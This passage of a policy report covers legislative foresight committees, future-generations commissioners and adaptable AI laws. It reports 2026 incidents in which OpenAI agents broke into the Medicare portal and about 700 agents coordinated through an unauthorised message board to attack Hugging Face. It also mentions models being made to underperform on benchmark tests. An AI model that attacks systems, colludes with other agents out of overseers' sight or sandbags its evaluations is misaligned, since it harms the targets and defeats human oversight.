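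In *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, the Finnish political scientists Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) draw on 18 interviews with people who had worked in or with the committee. They identify three ways it could influence policy. It brings opposition parties, researchers and campaign groups into work that officials would otherwise do alone. It makes the government explain its long-term plans to parliament. It gives citizens a chance to take part.

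Interviewees said that ministries generally thought well of the committee's reports. This is modest evidence, because many interviewees had helped run the committee or the government's side of the exchange. Koskimaa and Raunio say they did not try to measure the committee's direct effect on policy.

### Chile and brain data

Chile's Senate set up a Committee on Challenges of the Future in 2012. It has five members, hears from scientists in Chile and abroad, and helps organise a yearly public conference, the Congreso Futuro. It was also behind the creation of a science ministry in 2018.

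Its best-known achievement began with hearings on neurotechnology, devices that read or alter brain activity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and others warned that companies might one day collect and sell information about people's mental states. In October 2020 Senator Guido Girardi and other members of the committee proposed a constitutional amendment, which took effect a year later. It requires Chilean law to protect brain activity and information from it.

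Girardi later used the amendment himself. After leaving the Senate, he sued Emotiv, an American company that had stored data from a headset he wore to record his brain's electrical signals. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data.

Chile offers one of the clearest examples of a parliament turning a foresight hearing into an enforceable right. It worked because the senators went beyond a report and used their ordinary power to propose legislation, and their colleagues agreed. Brain data was also a fairly easy subject, since few Chilean businesses depended on collecting it. A proposal to restrict frontier AI in California or Washington would face much stronger opposition.

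### Influence and survival

*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* compares committees like these across the world. Its researchers surveyed 192 national legislatures in 2020. Only 16% replied, so the researchers also searched every parliament's website. They found eight committees and two research centres, and interviewed ten officials and legislators who knew them well. They also studied three bodies that had closed or lost their independence.

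They conclude that the more influence a parliamentary body for studying the future has, the harder it is for that body to survive. Members of parliament decide whether such a body continues, and they are unlikely to keep one that threatens their own power. Commissioners for future generations in Israel and Hungary could delay legislation, and neither post survived in its original form. Germany's Bundestag twice rejected a full committee on the future because established committees feared it would override them. South Korea created a research institute instead of a proposed committee because legislators and the finance ministry opposed the committee. The Speaker appoints the institute's president. Finland's committee has lasted partly because it interferes little with anyone else.

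The argument is plausible, but it rests on few cases. Half of the ten surviving bodies dated from 2018 or later, so they had had little time to fail. Argentina's Senate created a purely advisory Future Commission in 2019, and it closed within months when the government changed, before finishing its first report. The study attributes the closure to a lack of support among senators, which suggests that even bodies without power need political support.

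Estonia's parliamentary Foresight Centre tries to win that support by putting legislators on the panels that guide its research. About a third of members take part in some way, but only around 10% take an active interest. Chile's committee suggests another approach, since its influence came through senators proposing a law in the usual way, which threatened nobody's position. A foresight committee probably needs members who also sit on powerful committees and will use its findings there.

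### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States relied on expert staff instead. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology. Members felt "constantly outmanned and outgunned," as one put it, by the president's experts. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, supervised the office. Its reports set out options for Congress but did not recommend a specific policy.

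The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. The office's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for most of its last decade it had up to 143 permanent staff, plus many contractors.

One of OTA's reports proved useful after the office closed. In 1993 OTA warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington could kill up to three million people. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists. OTA had not predicted the attack, but legislators used the report's technical analysis to understand the threat, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*.

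Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) after Republicans, who wanted a smaller government, won control in the 1994 elections. Critics also complained that a full report could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress might have voted. Some conservatives thought the office was biased, especially after it doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. Its defenders replied that the doubts were correct on technical grounds.

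The main argument for closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was that other agencies already did the same work. Representative Ron Packard, who made that case in the House, admitted that OTA had done "a good job". Later experience did not support his argument. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which took over much of OTA's role, produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA had produced 750 documents. Many were short papers, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the drop was still very large. In 2019 GAO opened a dedicated science office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

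### Rebuilding expertise for AI

Congress still depends heavily on outsiders to explain AI, and where it lacks its own experts, it relies on briefings sponsored by companies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes think tanks that train congressional staff and take policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who works at one of these think tanks, says staff often come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI.

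On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and Representative Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) gives AI as one of the main reasons. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the bill would amend it.

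The design addresses the old complaints. Only committee chairs, the supervising board and the director could start a study at OTA. Under the new design, any member could ask for technical help and get an answer within 14 days. The board would have to split major assessments as evenly as practicable between the parties' requests and publish the director's report on the split each year, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The office would also scan for emerging technologies and could borrow scientists from universities and companies for up to a year.

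The 14-day rule would make the office more useful to busy legislators, and so harder to abolish. But hundreds of members could send it questions, and answering those about current bills might leave its small staff no time to study the next decade. Borrowing scientists from AI companies would also introduce the conflicts of interest that the office was supposed to reduce, although the bill requires safeguards.

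Funding is the more immediate problem. According to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, the bill specifies no funding, and the most recent request was for $6 million. OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million in 2019 prices. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent $26 million. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this one will lapse if it does not pass by 3 January 2027.

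### Task forces and caucuses

Legislators can set up a temporary panel much faster than a permanent office. In the last Congress, Obernolte helped lead a bipartisan House task force on AI. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he drew on its recommendations in planning to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a permanent basis in law. The task force had ended by June 2026, but Obernolte was still in Congress, and that month he and Representative Trahan published a draft bill that would make CAISI permanent and authorise $100 million a year for it until 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI still had no statute of its own in early December.

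A caucus is a still looser body, a voluntary group of members with no power to summon witnesses or amend a bill. On 19 November 2026, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) says the caucus will develop and endorse bills, inform members' offices, raise public awareness and help shape federal policy. It will also bring developers, experts and officials together to brief Congress when a serious AI incident occurs.

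The caucus has 26 founding members besides its three chairs. Seven are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. The founding members range from Obernolte to Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI. This range of views could help the caucus find votes for modest measures, but its members may struggle to agree on stronger ones.

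The caucus's rapid briefings would be useful, but they would begin only after something had gone wrong. A select committee with its own staff and the power to hold hearings could do more. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October. However, Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

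Britain's Parliament has a similar informal group on AI, with members from both Houses. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) records a session on AI agents and models intended to lead to human-level general intelligence. The speakers included an executive from the software company IFS and a partner in a commercial law firm. They may well have been informative, but a group without technical staff can do little to check what such speakers say.

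### Did anyone foresee the incidents of 2026?

On 15 June 2026 the Government Office for Science listed AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic technical progress. Four days later OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and other agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The office works for ministers, not Parliament, and its general warning came too late for any legislature to use.

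POST's 2024 scan had looked at nearer problems, such as retraining workers and the lack of guidelines for technology at work. In a separate article, POST observed that advanced technology had increased the scale and sophistication of cybercrime. Both concerns were reasonable, but a legislator could not have learned from such general warnings what to put in a bill about AI agents.

The US Congress responded mainly after the event. On 15 September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to move quickly on AI legislation. Their letter cited an independent review that found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The members pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills already available.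 The House then began its election recess a day early, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. Congress already had proposals and had not voted on them, so more foresight would not have solved that problem.

In September, British legislators also cited the July attack when they called for a new regulator. Witnesses had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that nobody could fully understand or predict the behaviour of large language models, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. A member of Parliament has separately introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but bills without government backing rarely become law.

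California acted earlier, without a committee for the future. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study frontier models. They published their report in June 2025, while the legislature was working on SB 53, and Senator Wiener used it to revise the bill. Newsom signed the law that September, months before the Medicare and Hugging Face attacks. The experts had a particular bill to improve and a sponsor who wanted their advice, advantages that Finland's committee usually lacks.

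## Commissioners and guardians for future generations

A foresight committee can tell legislators what may happen in 2080, but the people who will be alive then can't reward legislators for acting on that information. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed an official to represent future generations.

### Interests without a vote

The case for such officials starts from the democratic principle that people should have some say in decisions that seriously affect them. Someone born in 2050 will live with today's choices about energy, debt and AI, but cannot vote, lobby or sue over them now. In Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*, Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, says that about 360,000 people will be born in the country of three million in the next 20 years.

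The main academic collection on the subject is González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016), *Institutions for Future Generations*. It includes a chapter by the political theorist Anja Karnein on whether anyone can represent future generations. Voters normally choose their representatives and can dismiss them, but unborn people can do neither. A guardian has to guess what they would want, and two guardians could disagree. One might support nuclear power to protect future people from climate change, while another might oppose it to spare them the waste. Future voters can't settle the argument, and whoever wins it could overrule living people in their name. JESC's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2023), from a Jesuit policy centre in Brussels, asks whether this would be representation or "dictatorship in the name of the future".

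The best reply to the objection that future generations can't choose or dismiss their guardian is that living people already govern them without their permission. Abolishing the guardian would not change that, and it would leave nobody with the job of arguing for future generations. Courts appoint guardians for small children, who can't choose or dismiss them either. Some future interests are also easy to guess. Whatever people in 2080 think about nuclear power, they will want drinkable water and will not want an engineered epidemic.

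The democratic case is much stronger for a guardian who can investigate and publish findings than for one who can veto laws. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, favour an ombudsman, an official who looks into complaints but cannot compel anyone to obey. They think parliaments would accept such an office more readily, and that ombudsmen in other fields have sometimes made a political difference without binding powers. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, argues that most of the proposals published alongside it would share political power more fairly between generations and only slightly limit what living people may decide. But a government can ignore a guardian who only gives advice, so an office that is easy to justify democratically may achieve little.

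### Israel, Hungary and Wales

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. An ad hoc parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, a former judge. The World Future Council (2016), which campaigns for such offices, describes the commission as a body inside parliament that could examine all legislation for harm to future generations and propose its own bills. The commission could also delay bills. Because a delay near the end of a parliamentary session can kill a bill, this power gave the commission what NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* calls an informal veto.

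The Knesset let its Commission for Future Generations lapse in 2006, after one term. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), a British charity, attributes this to the commission's cost and to members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it was "depriving us of our role". The democratic objection was therefore practical as well as philosophical, because the members who felt overruled could close the office.

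Hungary's parliament created its post in 2007 and filled it the next year with Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer. He could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and press officials to suspend projects that threatened the environment. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, parliament merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office, and the guardian for future generations became a deputy with less power to act alone. Fülöp's powers may have made him enemies, but the merger also affected other ombudsmen. Hungary therefore provides weaker evidence than Israel that strong guardians do not last.

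The Welsh office has the weakest formal powers of the three. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 sets seven goals for Wales, such as a healthier and more equal country, and requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The commissioner promotes this principle and advises public bodies on it. His strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to review how a public body is working. The body must give him evidence and reply to his recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

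| | Israel | Hungary, before 2012 | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Protect future generations in legislation | Protect the environment for present and future people | Promote long-term thinking in public bodies |
| Strongest power | Delay bills | Intervene in court and press for the suspension of harmful projects | Review a public body, which must reply |
| Budget | Part of parliament's | Part of the ombudsmen's shared budget | About £1.6 million a year |
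| Main use | Opinions on bills | Environmental complaints | Advice, and a few formal reviews |
| Fate | Closed in 2006 | Reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 | Still operating |

Much of the favourable writing about these offices comes from campaigners and former office-holders, who know the work well but are probably less critical of it than others would be. Göpel and Pearce (2013), for example, wrote a brochure for the World Future Council using material from both Fülöp and his successor.

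### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision linked to the Welsh Act concerns a proposed 14-mile motorway around Newport. The road would have relieved congestion on the M4 by crossing the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. A public inquiry sat for 83 days, and its inspector found a "compelling case" for building. He thought that new habitat would leave the Levels larger and in better ecological condition in the medium term, according to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019). (The Senedd is the Welsh parliament.)

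Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, objected that the road was a "short-term, 20th century solution" that did not support the Act's ambitions (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road in June 2019, although the government had already spent £114 million on its development.

Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*, gave two reasons for refusing the road. His cabinet had decided in April that it could not afford the road alongside its other plans, so there was no prospect of building it in the foreseeable future. He would have refused the road even if it had been affordable, because he gave more weight than the inspector to permanent damage to the Gwent Levels. He mentions the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act only near the end of his letter, in a list of legal duties,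 where he concludes that refusing the road would not breach it.

The Act probably did not decide the result, since the lack of money was enough to stop the road, but it may have influenced how much ministers cared about the wetland. In his letter, Drakeford says he took account of the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires ministers to set, but his reasoning does not depend on them. Walker gives the Act more credit. In *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, Emily Price reports him saying that it helped protect habitats and prevent huge costs to future generations.

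The decision may not last either. In October 2026 a new government announced an 18-month study of road-based solutions for the same stretch of motorway (Welsh Government, *Plans for third Menai crossing and roads-based solution for M4 around Newport*). Groves (2026) reports in *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* that Labour, whose ministers had scrapped the relief road, then put forward a motion calling the new plans "inadequate". Walker can advise against a new road but cannot stop it.

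### The 2026 review of the Welsh Act

The latest official review is the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (March 2026). The committee took evidence from public bodies and campaigners and heard from nearly 350 citizens, few of whom had heard of the Act. It found good practice in places but no system-wide change. It also quotes the Auditor General's report of April 2025, which found that the Act was influencing long-term planning but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. One council complained that preparing the assessments and plans the Act requires took up nearly half of each five-year planning cycle.

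Several witnesses said nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. In at least one partial exception, a seaweed farm relied on the Act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence, according to Stephen Price in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*.

By the time of the review, commissioners had used the section 20 power only twice, both times under Howe. She told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act. But reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules had stopped Walker from saving money for them. His whole budget is about £1 for every £19,000 that the Welsh public sector spends. Walker has since used the power again, for the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) of Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy").

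The committee wants the government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. It also recommends that the Senedd, not ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner. The previous government said it had deliberately given people no enforceable rights under the Act. Some public bodies feared that lawsuits would replace cooperation with box-ticking, but climate campaigners replied that box-ticking was already common.

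Both recommendations are sensible. A commissioner who can sue still has to persuade a judge that a public body broke a law, and elected members can amend that law if they dislike the result. This makes the power to sue much easier to defend democratically than Israel's power of delay. The committee wants the government to finish a draft review of the Act by June 2027, so any change is some way off.

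### Assemblies and a second chamber

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose going further in "Longtermist Institutional Reform" (2021). Harris, in *Summary*, lists four of their recommendations: research institutes inside government, a futures assembly, posterity impact statements and a separate legislative house for future generations.

A futures assembly would consist of randomly selected citizens, balanced to resemble the population and instructed to represent people not yet born. Its members would not need to win elections or please donors. Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, shows that ordinary people can handle difficult questions. Its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it influenced the country's climate plan. But abortion law mostly affects people alive now, so the Irish example is weaker evidence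 of whether citizens would make real sacrifices for their great-grandchildren.

A second chamber could do more than advise, particularly if it could block bills, but the democratic objection would then apply in full. Its members would also have their own politics, and companies would lobby them as they do other legislators. In the collection, Michael MacKenzie proposes a milder version, a randomly selected chamber with general duties, whose members would have to weigh future interests against present ones rather than speak for only one side.

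In the same collection, Simon Caney, then a political theorist at Oxford, proposes reforms that would leave elected politicians in charge. Each new government would publish its long-term plans, and parliament would debate the future on a set day every year. A parliamentary committee and an independent council would examine the government's record using long-term performance measures. These reforms look much easier to enact than a new chamber, and Israel's experience suggests they would last longer. They would also be easier to ignore, since a government could take part in the debate without changing its policies.

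### A posterity impact statement for an AI bill

A posterity impact statement would set out a bill's likely effects on future people before legislators vote, much as an environmental impact assessment does for a new dam. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A statement on this clause would need estimates of what a suspension would cost, how often officials would use the power, how much each suspension would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and how much worse a catastrophe would make the future.

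The cost is the easiest part to estimate. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion would lose about $616 million if it lost all its sales for 45 days. This only roughly approximates the loss to society, because some customers would switch to a rival while others would lose more than they had paid. Estimating how often officials would use the power is harder. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models is the obvious precedent, but it was carried out under a different law.

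Nobody can reliably estimate how much a suspension would reduce the danger, but the statement could still include the reduction needed to justify the suspension. Suppose the feared catastrophe is an epidemic that kills a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use. The deaths would count as a loss of $10 trillion, so a suspension costing $616 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the epidemic by more than about 1 in 16,000. Legislators would then have a definite figure to debate, but no test can show whether suspending a particular model would reduce the risk by that much.

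Counting future people makes the result depend mostly on ethics. If the catastrophe wiped out humanity and the statement included a trillion people who would then never be born, the break-even figure would fall to about 1 in 16 billion, and almost any suspension would look worthwhile. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist have lost anything. Many economists also give less weight to harm that comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a million deaths a century from now would count as about 52,000, and at 1% as about 370,000.

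A good statement of a bill's effects on future generations would publish its assumptions and give a range of estimates instead of a single total. Someone other than the bill's sponsor should write it, since a department that wants a power has an incentive to conclude that future generations would want it too. The statement would be most useful for slower effects that a sponsor might leave out, such as developers moving their research abroad or a future government using the power against its critics.

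### What the guardians have said about AI

These offices have said little about the dangers of frontier models. Israel's closed long before such models existed, and Hungary's has concentrated on the environment. The Welsh commissioner has paid more attention to AI, making it an area of focus in his strategy for 2023 to 2030. Khub's *Cymru Can* (2024) summarises the concerns as human rights, fairness and a shortage of digital skills. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has three pages on "AI & the Future".

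In November 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales called for the country to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance on them. He cited their demands on energy and water, their effect on the climate and the lack of public involvement. Stephen Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that polling by the commissioner's office found 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' use of natural resources. The government replied that it would publish planning principles before the end of the year.

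*Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* reports that on 2 December ministers announced they were discussing a new data centre and energy park at Shipton, a former opencast coal mine. They had not agreed to the moratorium. Walker's concerns are reasonable for a Welsh official, because Wales controls planning permission and has no frontier developers to regulate. But a data centre's water use is a small part of how AI could affect people born in 2050.

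The United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024, is not legally binding and also deals with new technology only in general terms. Governments put their specific commitments on AI in the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same day. The compact called for the scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025. The UN has also proposed a special envoy for future generations. An envoy could press governments on frontier AI, which no national guardian has yet done, but would have no more power over developers than the panel has.

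## Laws designed to be updated as AI changes

A warning from a foresight committee or a future generations commissioner has no legal effect until the law changes. Passing a new statute took California a year and the EU more than three, so legislators have looked for ways to keep AI laws current without passing new ones. They can let officials amend the details, require regular reviews, set duties that apply if models gain abilities they do not yet have, give the law an expiry date, or relax some rules for companies that agree to a supervised trial.

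### Delegated rulemaking

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on delegated rulemaking. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would have to review those requirements at least once a year. The Under Secretary would also define which changes to a model require a new risk assessment, a decision that California leaves to each developer.

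The bill would require the Under Secretary to follow the usual federal procedure of publishing a draft rule, inviting comments and answering the important ones. This gives companies and critics a chance to catch mistakes, but it often takes a year or more, and opponents can then challenge the rule in court. An understaffed agency, or one that answers to a president who dislikes regulation, may also miss its deadline or write a weak rule.

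In the EU, the Commission can use "delegated acts" to amend the AI Act's compute threshold and its list of high-risk uses. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have a limited time to object. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Delegated acts can change only "non-essential elements" of a law, so the Commission could not use one to make frontier developers obtain a licence.

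### How compute thresholds go out of date

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU sets its at 10²⁵. Training compute is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

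Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. A widely used figure from 2024, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is 2.83-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. The best current estimate is probably the one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is a fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches 60-fold by one method and 16-fold by another. Researchers often have to guess how much compute a company used, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends.

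The table takes an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today and shows how much it would need later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to reach the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 1 month |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

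Even at the threefold rate, a developer could reach the same ability after two years with about a ninth of the American threshold. At Epoch's best guess, it would need only a tenth of the EU threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and finds it dangerously good at hacking. At the tenfold rate, a rival could match it about 174 days later with 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the American rules.

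More capable models have already been trained with less compute. OpenAI probably used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI, which was under pressure from competitors, got results sooner by using a smaller model and doing more of the later stages of training. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) calculates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 9.67 × 10²⁴ operations for the first and main stage of training V4 Pro. That is just under the EU's threshold, but later training also counts and could have taken the total over it. Magic, a small American start-up, trained a model that predicts unseen text as well as V4 Pro did after that stage, using about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000.

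In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments relying on a compute threshold must lower it when developers can train dangerous models beneath it. But a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover Magic's largest current model, which cost about $4 million to train. If a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks compute controls would probably stop working altogether. He would therefore restrict some research into more efficient training, a far more intrusive measure than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

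### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years, but would allow only increases. The Under Secretary would also have to set it at a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking efficiency gains into account. These requirements conflict, because efficiency gains are mainly a reason to lower the threshold.

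There is a reasonable case for raising the threshold. The largest training runs have used about five times more compute each year, so at that rate the biggest would grow from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in two years. Many companies well behind the leaders could then cross a fixed threshold, a risk that the law firm Orrick raises about SB 53 in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A rising threshold suits a law meant only for the few leading developers, but not a law meant to cover every model that could help someone start an epidemic, because such a model is no safer when it becomes cheap to train.

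A change to the threshold would take effect at least 180 days after the Under Secretary published the final rule. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about threefold in those 180 days. At the slower rate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), one doubling every 131 days, it would grow 2.6-fold. If drafting and consultation add a year, the increase at the faster rate would be about 32-fold. Officials would then have designed the rule around much weaker models, although a model that handles tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous.

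Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by building on other models. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a finished model more computing power for each answer. The last method needs no extra training, and no existing threshold covers it.

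California does count the compute used for fine-tuning, but Lawfare points out that the law is unclear about what happens when one company adapts another's model. If the company must add the original developer's compute to its own, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't have to, a company such as Cursor, which makes coding tools, could offer a model close to the frontier with little oversight.

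### Tests, revenue and spending as thresholds

Each alternative to training compute would miss some dangerous models and give companies a different way to avoid the law.

| Threshold | Can a company know before training? | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Efficiently trained models | Build on another company's model |
| Benchmark scores | No | Abilities the tests do not cover | Train or test the model so that it scores badly |
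| Revenue | Usually | Start-ups and models not yet on sale | Delay sales while using the model internally |
| Development spending | Usually | Capable models that cost little | Get cheap computing power from an investor |
| Distance behind the best models | No | Dangerous models that are no longer new | Understate the model's scores |

Hassabis's plan uses benchmarks, which would identify a capable model however little a company had spent training it. Hassabis expects the label "frontier lab" to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to score well, but that reason would weaken once the label also brought compulsory tests. A benchmark threshold also cannot trigger a requirement to protect a model's weights during training, since nobody yet knows the finished model's score.

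Revenue is easier to verify and spares small firms from paperwork, but it is a weak indicator of danger. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a company could not avoid it by moving sales to a subsidiary.

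The FRONTIER Act also guards against some accounting tricks. The bill adds up development spending over three years and counts it regardless of how the company treats it for financial reporting or tax. A company could still describe some research salaries as customer support, and auditors might struggle to prove otherwise.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favors a moving definition that covers models within about 12 months of the best. This would keep the law focused on the leading developers without amendments. But a model that could help make a biological weapon might fall outside the law just because newer models had overtaken it.

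A law would be harder to game if it used compute or spending to decide which companies must have their models tested, and the test results to decide which models need stronger safeguards. The EU already has some of this flexibility, because the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Developers can contest the classification, and Novelli and colleagues warn that wealthy ones could do so to delay the stricter rules.

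### Compulsory reviews

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed in August 2026, and they still appeared to be pending in early December.

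According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must aim for definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. It must also match a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. These criteria favour definitions based on compute and revenue over those based on benchmarks. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face. The review also concerns only which models and companies the law covers, so it need not consider which incidents they must report.

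The department can recommend changes but cannot make them. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to reassure opponents. Newsom wrote in his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that AI regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but changing SB 53's threshold still requires a new statute.

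The incidents of 2026 led to a quicker and broader review. On 18 September, Newsom gave a group of experts two months to propose changes to California's AI laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that he asked them to consider adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the events developers must report.

The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, license auditors, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. None of this is law yet, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

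This review depended on the governor wanting one. A statute could instead require a special review within, say, 60 days of a serious incident, in addition to the yearly one.

### Duties that start when a capability appears

An if-then clause sets out a duty in advance that takes effect only once a model can do something specified. For example, if a model can break into a hospital network unaided, a law might bar its developer from releasing it until an approved tester confirms that the safeguards work. Legislators would not need to predict when models will gain that ability, and the law would place little burden on developers of weaker models.

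*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes company policies of this kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have. SB 53 requires large developers to set such thresholds but lets them choose their own.

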